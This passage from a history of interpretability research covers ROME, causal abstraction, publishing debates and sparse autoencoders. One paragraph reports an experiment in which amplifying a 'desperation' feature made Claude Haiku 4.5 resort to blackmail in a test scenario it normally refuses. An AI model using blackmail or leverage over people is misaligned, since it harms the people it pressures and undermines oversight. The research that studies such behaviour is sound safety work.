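Nanda and colleagues could then look for the circle algorithm at earlier points in training. They measured how well the model did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did without them. The algorithm grew steadily from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. A capability that seems to appear suddenly may therefore have been developing for some time, which matters if the capability is dangerous.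 But the researchers could make these measurements only because they knew the final algorithm, and they could not predict when the jump would come. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still named grokking as the setting where researchers had demonstrated such measures most completely.

Even on this task, the circle algorithm is not the only solution. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites a 2023 finding by Zhong and colleagues that transformers learn one of two algorithms for modular addition, known as "Clock" and "Pizza". *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the work to other mathematical operations and notes that the Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves, are specific to modular addition.

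### Where a model stores facts

Meanwhile, university groups were studying everyday factual knowledge in larger open-weight models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The team came from MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion, and included David Bau, who had co-written *Network Dissection*, and Yonatan Belinkov, who had co-organized BlackboxNLP.

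Their method, causal tracing, is another form of activation patching. They ran the model normally and saved its activations, then ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it usually lost the answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one saved activation. The effect of that activation is

effect = P("Seattle" with noise and the restored activation) − P("Seattle" with noise)

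The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single activation recovered as much as 8.7 points. An important group of activations was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where MLPs contributed far more than attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs look up facts, and tested this by changing one. Part of an MLP is a matrix *W* that turns one vector into another. They treated it as a memory in which a key *k*, standing for "Space Needle", retrieves a value *v*, standing for what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they found a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" and changed the matrix to

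*W*(new) = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*\*. The researchers chose the vector *u*, based on the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, to disturb other memories as little as possible. They called the method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing.

On a set of deliberately false facts, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in essentially every case. The edit also worked on 96.4% of rephrased prompts, and the model still preferred the right answer for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the false facts just as well, but the model then preferred the right answer for only 40.4% of prompts about similar subjects. However, ROME edited only one fact at a time.

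Despite this success, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit. The researchers, at Google and the University of North Carolina, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. If tracing finds the best place to edit, edits should work better at layers where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

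Hase and colleagues found that ROME worked well at almost every layer, with average scores above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, but it also means that a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. The result held for other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location ought to help, but tracing added at most about 3 percentage points of explained variation in any version.

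Hase and colleagues suggested that a model accumulates information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. On this view, causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model runs, which may differ from where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They still credited tracing with revealing the role of MLPs at the end of the subject's name. The result was discouraging for anyone hoping to remove a dangerous ability by first finding it.

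### Causal abstraction

At Stanford, Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and their colleagues developed the swaps they had used on BERT in 2020 into a general test of explanations. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) start with an algorithm that might explain a network and match each of the algorithm's variables to a location inside the network. They then change a variable and its matching location in the same way and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output.

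Their example is a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it first computes *S* = *x* + *y* and stores it at location *L*, then adds *z*. For the input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm gives 6. If *S* instead takes the value it has for (4, 5, 6), which is 9, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. An *interchange intervention* makes the corresponding change to the network by running it on (1, 2, 3) while replacing the activations at *L* with those from (4, 5, 6). If the network also outputs 12, and matches the algorithm for every other pair of inputs, then *L* plays the role of *S*. When all the algorithm's variables pass this test, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

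If *L* also held a copy of *z* that the network never used, a probe would still detect the copy, but an interchange intervention would show that it had no effect. Geiger and colleagues applied these interventions to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences that combine words like "every", "no" and "not" in difficult ways. A version of BERT got 88.5% right and partly matched a logic-based algorithm, while an older type of network got 46% right and showed no match.

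Researchers must propose an algorithm before running the test, whereas Wang and colleagues worked theirs out by studying the attention heads. The result also depends on how freely researchers may match the algorithm's variables to activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) allows a variable to be spread over many neurons, which is consistent with what was known about features. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that a mapping can be so complex that a match gives little insight into the network.

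### What carried over to other models

The methods spread quickly between the groups. Redwood's path patching and Meng and colleagues' causal tracing grew out of the same university paper on mediation analysis. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later described both in one mathematical framework, together with circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) showed that ROME also worked on a language model that isn't a transformer.

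Academic researchers, in turn, adopted Anthropic's vocabulary. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues at ETH Zürich studied how induction heads form in a simplified transformer. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that three of these dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head.

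The indirect-object task became a standard exercise. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it on GPT-2 small, partly because earlier results are available for comparison. The task's familiarity is now a problem for tests of AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that appears to discover the circuit might only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 described the circuit's main heads but wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

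The circuits carried over less well. Induction heads recur in many language models, but when Wang and colleagues first looked at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the heads that most affected the answer did not attend to either name. None of these studies found a hidden fault in a deployed model or changed a decision about one. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a one-layer model that could only add, and they thought larger models would require automated methods.

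## Publishing, funding and careers on each side

Anthropic published its work on induction heads on its own website, while Meng and colleagues published their work on factual memory at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, where anonymous reviewers help decide which papers are accepted. For several years the two routes reached largely separate readers, even though both groups were studying language models.

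### From a journal to a company website

The early circuits work on vision models appeared in Distill, an online journal that operated from 2016 to 2021 and encouraged interactive diagrams. In July 2021 its editors announced a one-year hiatus, which became indefinite. Olah and Cammarata helped draft the editors' statement, *Distill Hiatus* (2021), much of which argues against running a journal at all.

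The editors were volunteers, and several had burnt out. They had spent more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles, and then had to act as independent judges of them. Critics objected to how many articles the editors wrote, so the editors held back some of their own work that they thought readers would value. They had also stopped believing that a journal gave unusual formats more standing, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones still did not.

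They recommended that most researchers publish their own work online. They were unsure how many errors peer review catches, and thought reviewers' effort would do more good on important or disputed papers. But they also saw benefits in review, including that it can push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism. The lack of that pressure would soon matter in interpretability research.

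Anthropic follows the editors' advice on its Transformer Circuits site, where it publishes long papers on its own schedule, along with a series of short notes called *Circuits Updates*. Some of the notes cover minor points that the team never expects to turn into a paper. In the October 2026 edition, Ayonrinde and Lindsey make the series' usual request that readers treat the results like those of "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting.

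In the May 2026 edition, for example, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report a way to tell apart features that look the same. Two features in the model they studied respond to the word "green", but only one of them changes the model's answer about the colour of grass when suppressed. The other feeds into later features about the numerical colour codes that programmers use. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the one in each group that would change an answer if suppressed. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.446 from the usual descriptions of the features and 0.355 when it could also see which later features each one feeds into.

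The researchers then tried the idea on a safety problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises a well-known blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect.

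A conference might well have rejected this work, because ten groups is a small sample and the improvement is modest. Other researchers still benefit from hearing about it early. They can try the method on an open-weight model, but only Anthropic can repeat the blackmail experiment, because the weights of Haiku 4.5 are not public. A fast, informal report can still be one that outsiders can reproduce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their tool with code and a demonstration on Qwen, an open-weight model, and posted the full write-up on the forum LessWrong.

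Self-published work can also reach the general public before any reviewer has seen it. Newsroom America lists two examples that *MIT Technology Review* covered in 2026: Anthropic's July report of a "hidden space" inside its models that influences their reasoning, and Cammarata's October post. The magazine also quoted sceptics of the post, which gave readers a little of the scrutiny a review would have provided.

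### Forums, chat servers and closed meetings

Independent researchers mostly wrote for LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a community that, until mid-2023, shared most of its research on such forums, on blogs, in Discord and Slack channels, or at invitation-only workshops. It rarely used preprint servers or academic venues. The papers on the indirect-object circuit and modular addition were early exceptions because both appeared at a conference.

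People can post on a forum without an institutional affiliation and get detailed comments within a day. But because the newcomers published on forums, many university researchers did not know their community existed. The newcomers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

### The argument for withholding results

Some people in the forum community wanted to share results even less widely. They worried that understanding neural networks would help companies build more powerful ones faster than it would help anyone make them safe. As a compromise, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) proposed that researchers first show the work most likely to speed up AI progress to a small, trusted circle, and publish the rest widely.

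In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) argued that the field would have to become private before it succeeded, because he expected it to find serious improvements to AI before it learned enough to matter for safety. He thought it was not yet close to finding such improvements, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. He suggested a network of researchers from different organisations who would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more urgent to stop people publishing research directly about capabilities.

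Supporters of this view had one concrete case, a language model design called H3, introduced in a December 2022 paper. H3 largely replaces attention with a mechanism that needs less compute. When a text doubles in length, attention needs four times as much compute, while H3's mechanism needs only slightly more than twice as much. The H3 researchers credited Anthropic's induction heads paper as an inspiration, as did the team behind a successor called Hyena. A LessWrong post, *Interpretability externalities case study*, presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had until then been mostly theoretical.

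The replies to that post were sceptical. One commenter knew of other researchers who had credited interpretability with advances, but knew of none that had made it into state-of-the-art models. The commenter therefore thought a single paper like H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much, but conceded that one lasting advance could have a very large effect. Another thought significant barriers to publishing would be "toxic" to a young academic field, and that this harm outweighed some risk of speeding up AI.

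Both sides pointed out that far more people work on making AI more powerful than on understanding it. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post saw this as a reason to publish, since open results would make a large difference to the small field and little to the big one. A commenter on the H3 post drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if an insight can serve both purposes, the larger group will probably find a use for it first, especially if safety is the harder problem.

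Much then depends on whether researchers can gain the understanding they need for safety without also learning how to build stronger systems. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post doubted that they can. If a tool let people understand AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, well enough to rewrite it by hand as ordinary code, they would surely also learn how to improve it. A tool that falls far short of this is safe to publish but, on this view, won't help much with safety.

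A commenter on Soares's post raised a more practical objection. They saw interpretability more as a set of software tools than as a search for one big insight. Such tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them, and secrecy would prevent most of that. The commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months early if it meant anyone could inspect their own models fairly easily.

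The large open workshops of the following years suggest that most researchers chose to publish, though successfully withheld work would not appear in the public record. Some academics now regard better models as a goal of interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford University's website, recommends looking for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. It credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that interpretability never advances capabilities. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the essay counts informal analysis and trial and error as interpretability.

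### The quarrel over earlier work

From 2023 the newcomers published more often at academic conferences, and NLP researchers began to complain that the newcomers were reinventing known methods. One paper they criticized was a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on reading and controlling language models through their internal representations. Yonatan Belinkov, who co-founded BlackboxNLP, called it important work but said it failed to engage with "a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the missing work included direct precedents and better baselines.

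A second case is activation patching. In his 2022 guide to the field, Nanda mistakenly credited the technique to a paper Meng and colleagues published that year, although Vig's and Geiger's teams had used it in 2020. Wang and colleagues, however, credited Vig's paper. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

Both of these works were published online without review at an NLP venue, where a reviewer might have known the earlier papers. Omissions could also spread through teaching. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the reading on language models in popular tutorials often began with work from 2021 or 2022, so beginners never saw the older work. Their evidence for the quarrel is mostly public complaints, many from social media, and they don't count how often each community cited the other. The complaints show that prominent NLP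 researchers felt ignored, but not how common the problem was.

Saphra analyzed the papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and found that over three times as many cited CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, as cited any of the main NLP conferences. This suggests that the newcomers had picked up the habits of machine learning as a whole, though it doesn't excuse them. Many had come from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether.

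The newcomers preferred general machine learning conferences and their own new workshops to NLP venues. Until 2024, the Association for Computational Linguistics also restricted when researchers could post preprints, which put off people who were used to sharing results immediately. Mechanistic work could be hard to fit into any conference paper because it was often qualitative and had no standard benchmark.

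Belinkov publicly asked the newcomers to submit their work, and BlackboxNLP invited some of them to a panel on mechanistic interpretability at its 2023 meeting. At the panel, Nanda conceded that his community had tried to engage with academic conferences but not with the specialised NLP ones. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) listed mechanistic interpretability among the workshop's topics.

### Shared workshops and joint papers

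The first academic workshop devoted to mechanistic interpretability took place at ICML in Vienna in July 2024. Its Alignment Forum announcement, *Mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at ICML 2024* (2024), called it "a lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. The workshop's website (ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024) describes relatively separate threads of work in industry and academia, each with slightly different notation and terminology, and says the workshop aims to bring them together.

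The organisers came from academia and industry, and included Nanda at Google DeepMind, Mor Geva at Tel Aviv, Max Tegmark at MIT and two doctoral students at Berkeley. David Bau and Chris Olah gave talks. Saphra, who had criticised the split between the communities, was on the panel with Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Atticus Geiger, who by then worked at a small independent group.

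The workshop accepted 93 papers. The older BlackboxNLP workshop accepted 28 full papers in 2025, according to its *Accepted Papers*, though it lists other kinds of submission separately. The second mechanistic interpretability workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, attracted more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. They planned the programme for the third, at ICML 2026 in Seoul, around a debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Researchers in both companies and universities are divided over these goals.

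These workshops combined some habits of the two communities. Reviewing in 2024 was double-blind, and the workshop was non-archival, so accepted papers could still go to a conference or journal. The organisers welcomed software, coding tutorials, negative results and explanations of other people's ideas, which forum readers had long valued but conferences seldom accept. In 2024 they excluded papers that a peer-reviewed conference had already accepted. By 2026 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) also invited papers from the main ICML programme, so the workshop now covered finished work as well as early drafts.

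Academic reviewing still made things a little harder for outsiders. In 2024, the submission website could take up to two weeks to approve an account for anyone without an institutional email address, and submissions were open for 17 days.

Review also affects which results people bother to write up. The 2024 workshop judged papers on originality and novelty, technical strength and relevance. A careful repetition of someone else's experiment scores badly on originality, even if it is what readers most need. Competition for places adds to the pressure. ICML 2026 received 23,918 submissions and gave "spotlight" status to the top 2.2%, or roughly 530 papers. Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026) announces that a paper by two of its researchers on a fast interpretability method was among them, but does not report what the paper found.

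Some academic organisers are trying to correct for this. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) adds a special track, with its own challenge, on whether interpretability analyses are reproducible and reliable. The Actionable Interpretability workshop asked for comparisons between interpretability methods and alternatives such as prompting or further training. These measures address weaknesses in both academic and company work, but they can't give reviewers access to closed models.

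Regional meetings also brought people together. Most speakers at the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI, 2024) came from universities, and one panel discussed how the field could help keep AI safe.

The broadest joint publication of these years is a list of unsolved problems. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote it for the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The authors' listed employers break down as follows:

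| Type of employer | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent groups | 15 | 52% |
| Universities | 9 | 31% |
| Frontier companies | 5 | 17% |

Six of the independent authors worked at Apollo Research. Three of the company authors were at Anthropic, two were at Google DeepMind and none were at OpenAI. This shared authorship is a real change from early 2023, when much of the newer community's work never reached academic readers. But researchers can agree on a list of problems without sharing models or data, so the paper is weaker evidence of collaboration than a joint experiment would be.

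### Grants, training programmes and jobs

Much of the early money for independent work came from donors worried about catastrophic risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Universities can also draw on public money. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has paid for a shared computing facility for this kind of research.

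The grants and the enthusiasm around them also influenced academics. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue, partly in jest, that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and the meetings have free pizza. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech said in 2024 that incoming doctoral students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. NLP researchers who had studied model internals for years therefore had good reasons to call their work "mechanistic". The convergence is hard to measure because some of it is a change of label.

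Training programmes let people enter the field without a doctorate. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS, which has run since 2021, as a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning. In the summer of 2024, MATS had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, and its ten weeks of research in Berkeley covered interpretability and several other safety topics. Some of the scholars' work went to NeurIPS workshops, and scholars contributed to a study of AI debate that won a best-paper award at ICML. One scholar co-founded Decode Research, a non-profit that builds interpretability tools. The Anthropic Fellows Program brings participants closer to a company, since fellows such as Ayonrinde work with Anthropic's staff.

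A doctoral student usually needs peer-reviewed papers to get an academic job, so a supervisor has to consider whether a project will pass review. A company researcher can spend months on a question that no conference would reward, but the company decides what to release. People can move between these settings quite easily. Nanda, for example, went from Anthropic to independent research and then to Google DeepMind. Others, like Belinda Li, are affiliated with both a university and a company.

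A field that relies on donors with one main concern can lose funding if they change their minds. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe noted that people worried about catastrophic AI risk were already questioning the value of mechanistic interpretability. They warned that if that community turned away from it, many researchers might leave and some of the funding could disappear. They expected other researchers to continue out of scientific curiosity.

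## From 2023: sparse autoencoders and the gap in computing power and model access

In autumn 2023, two teams published nearly the same method for splitting a language model's activations into features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) appeared first, from a team that mostly worked at independent groups. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) followed from Anthropic within weeks. By the next summer, companies were applying the method to models that outsiders could not inspect, using feature dictionaries thousands of times larger than the first team's.

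### Superposition

Both teams wanted a better unit of analysis than the neuron. Attention heads were not a suitable replacement. Sharkey and colleagues note that they too respond to unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. Both teams therefore started from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

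Anthropic's researchers had tested this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using a network simple enough to check by hand. It compresses a list of *n* feature strengths, *x*, into a shorter list of *m* numbers, *h*, and then tries to recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = max(0, *W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Let *W* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. If only the first feature is present, *h* is 1 and the network recovers (1, 0). If only the second is present, *h* is −1 and it recovers (0, 1). If both are present, they cancel out and the network recovers neither.

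Suppose that two features share a network's only dimension and that each appears independently in 1% of inputs. Both appear together, and cancel out, once in 10,000 inputs. If the network reserved the dimension for the first feature, it would miss the second once in every 100 inputs. Superposition works well here because the features are rare. If each appeared in half of all inputs, they would cancel out in a quarter of them.

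*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate stage of the same toy model, in which some features share dimensions and the network drops others.

The model in *Toy Models of Superposition* correctly predicts that neurons with one meaning and neurons with several can occur in the same layer of a real network. The paper cautions that its results on how features are arranged geometrically, and on how they develop during training, may not carry over to real networks.

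If superposition is the problem, one solution is to train models that don't have it. Bricken and colleagues tried this and gave up. They forced networks to activate very few neurons at a time, even just one, and the neurons still had several meanings. To explain why, they imagined a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token:

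- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts that case perfectly and has to guess among three options otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two options. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although this model has no superposition at all.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

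The alternative is to leave the model as it is and look for its features afterwards. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to do so using only a few entries from a large dictionary. It has two parts, which process one activation vector *x* at a time:

encoder: *f* = max(0, *E*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

decoder: *x̂* = *Df* + *c*

The encoder produces one number for each entry in the dictionary, giving the strength of that feature. Each column of the decoder matrix *D* is a feature's direction, so the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *b* and *c* to minimise

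loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, weighted by *λ*. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

Suppose an activation has two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can write the activation (3, 4) as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the penalty is 7*λ* using two directions and 5*λ* using one. Training therefore pushes the SAE toward using only the third direction, without any human label for what that direction means.

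As a side effect, the penalty shrinks every feature. With *λ* = 1, a strength of exactly 5 gives a loss of 5, while a strength of 4.5 gives 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75, so the SAE does better by slightly underestimating the feature. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty and kept only the *k* strongest features for each input, a method called TopK. Google DeepMind prefers JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the example, the activation matches the three directions with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. TopK with *k* = 1, or JumpReLU with thresholds of 4.5, would keep the 5 at full strength and discard the others.

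OpenAI and Google DeepMind call dictionary entries "latents" and reserve "feature" for what the model itself represents. The two may not match. A broad latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and it isn't obvious which version the model uses.

### Naming and checking a feature

Training produces directions without names. To find out what a direction means, researchers look at the text that activates it most strongly, propose a description and test it. Bricken and colleagues did this in unusual detail for a feature that seemed to respond to Arabic script:

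1. **Does it fire only on Arabic script?** Mostly. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active.
2. **Does it fire on all Arabic script?** No. It missed some cases of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature fired instead.
3. **Does the model use it?** Yes. When the researchers set it to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters.
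4. **Is it just a neuron?** No. The neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.
5. **Do other models have it?** A second model, which differed only in its random starting weights, had a feature whose activity correlated with the first one's at 0.91.

The third check is the strongest. The SAE was trained only on activations, not on their effects, so a sensible effect on the output is independent evidence. However, the researchers deliberately chose features that were easy to check. A script is much easier to recognise automatically than, say, references to fantasy games.

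Nobody can repeat all this by hand for thousands of features, so Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads text that activates a feature and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will activate on other text, and the feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features in one dictionary, a feature described as "the number '5'" and some weaker associations scored 0.57, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning the predictions tended slightly in the wrong direction.

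A vague description can do well on these scores. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" covered every real case and scored well, even though it also predicted many false ones. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used a test that counts both missed cases and false positives. A model uses the description to sort a shuffled list of texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't.

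Even a high automated interpretability score may be weak evidence about the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a problem similar to that of the saliency maps that looked convincing on an untrained network. Causal checks are therefore hard to do without, although they take more work.

### From small models to GPT-4

The two 2023 papers had different strengths. Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which have many layers, like commercial models. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, partly because a feature's effect on the output is easy to calculate with no later layers. They acknowledged that this made their results less likely to generalise, but cited work on models with more layers as a reason for confidence that they would.

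Cunningham and colleagues also tried their features on the indirect-object task, patching feature strengths between two sentences with different recipients. Shifting the model's prediction by a given amount took fewer patches with SAE features than with directions from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. An autoencoder without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. But on the automated scores, the SAE's lead over other methods shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last.

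The companies' advantage was scale. Anthropic trained its SAEs on 8 billion activations, while Cunningham and colleagues used about 7 million for the dictionaries in their indirect-object experiment. In Bricken and colleagues' subjective judgement, more data made the features "sharper" and easier to interpret.

Hoagy Cunningham co-wrote Anthropic's next major paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the same model that customers were using. The largest had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text.

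Other features related to deception, biological weapons and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these features, since a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie. But they had shown that the method still worked on a commercial model, which had been in doubt.

A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They also reduced the share of dead features, which stop responding to any input during training and waste computing power. About 65% of the features in Anthropic's largest SAE were dead, compared with 7% in OpenAI's.

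| Work | Model | Features in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia 70M and 410M | Twice the number of dimensions, in the main comparison |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1 million, 4 million and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million |

The largest dictionaries still lost a great deal. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model then predicted text. The altered GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The more common measure compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero, and the same SAE scores 98.2% on it. Zeroing a layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction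 scores well by comparison.

### What one autoencoder costs

The number of additions and multiplications needed to train an SAE depends on the width of the activations, the size of the dictionary and the number of training tokens. For example, an SAE might be trained on 4 billion tokens, with activations of width 4,096 and a dictionary of 65,536 features.

1. **Size.** The encoder and decoder each have 4,096 × 65,536 weights, which makes about 537 million in total.
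2. **Training.** Each weight needs about two operations per token to compute the output and four more to work out how to adjust it. That is 6 × 537 million × 4 billion, or 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.
3. **Running the model.** The SAE needs activations to learn from. A width of 4,096 is typical of a model with 8 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and each parameter takes about two operations per token. That is 2 × 8 billion × 4 billion, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Stopping at the middle layer would halve this.

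The total is 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, most of them from running the model. An H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the job takes a little over two days on one chip. It would take about a week on an A100, the H100's predecessor.

A university group can therefore train one SAE, but researchers usually train several versions to find a good balance between sparsity and accuracy. If they save the activations and reuse them, each further SAE takes only about nine hours on the H100, but the saved activations, 4 billion vectors of 4,096 numbers, fill about 66 terabytes at the usual 32-bit precision. Circuit research also needs SAEs at many points in the model. Training them at three points in each of 32 layers would take about 38 days on one H100, and storing all the activations would take more than 6 petabytes.

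The computation needed to train a dictionary rises steeply for frontier models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width. If it matched GPT-3's width of 12,288, a dictionary of 16 million features would have about 400 billion weights, more than twice as many as GPT-3 itself. Training it on 40 billion tokens would take roughly 10²³ operations, about a third as many as training GPT-3 took. OpenAI avoided much of this computation by skipping calculations for inactive features.

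Even Anthropic could not afford to build a complete dictionary of features. According to the news site DailyAI, Anthropic's researchers thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding them all.

University hardware is modest by comparison. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Only about a tenth had access to H100s, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower. The sample is small. Researchers on shared clusters also have to wait in queues, so a job that needs a week of computing takes longer to finish.

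### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind responded to this problem by training SAEs for other researchers to use. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) observed that the cost of training SAEs limited research outside industry, and that some of the best work had used proprietary models. They released SAEs for every layer of two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for selected layers of Gemma 2 27B.

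The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. Training them used over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, or at least 6 × 10²² operations. That is about 800 times as much as the single SAE above required, and would take one H100 about five years.

The team's figures for individual SAEs are close to the estimate above. An SAE with about 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion activations take about 24 hours. To keep the chips supplied with data, the team had to read more than a gigabyte of activations per second from disk for one SAE on the 9B model. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 22 petabytes), having calculated that storing them for up to 100 days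 was at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

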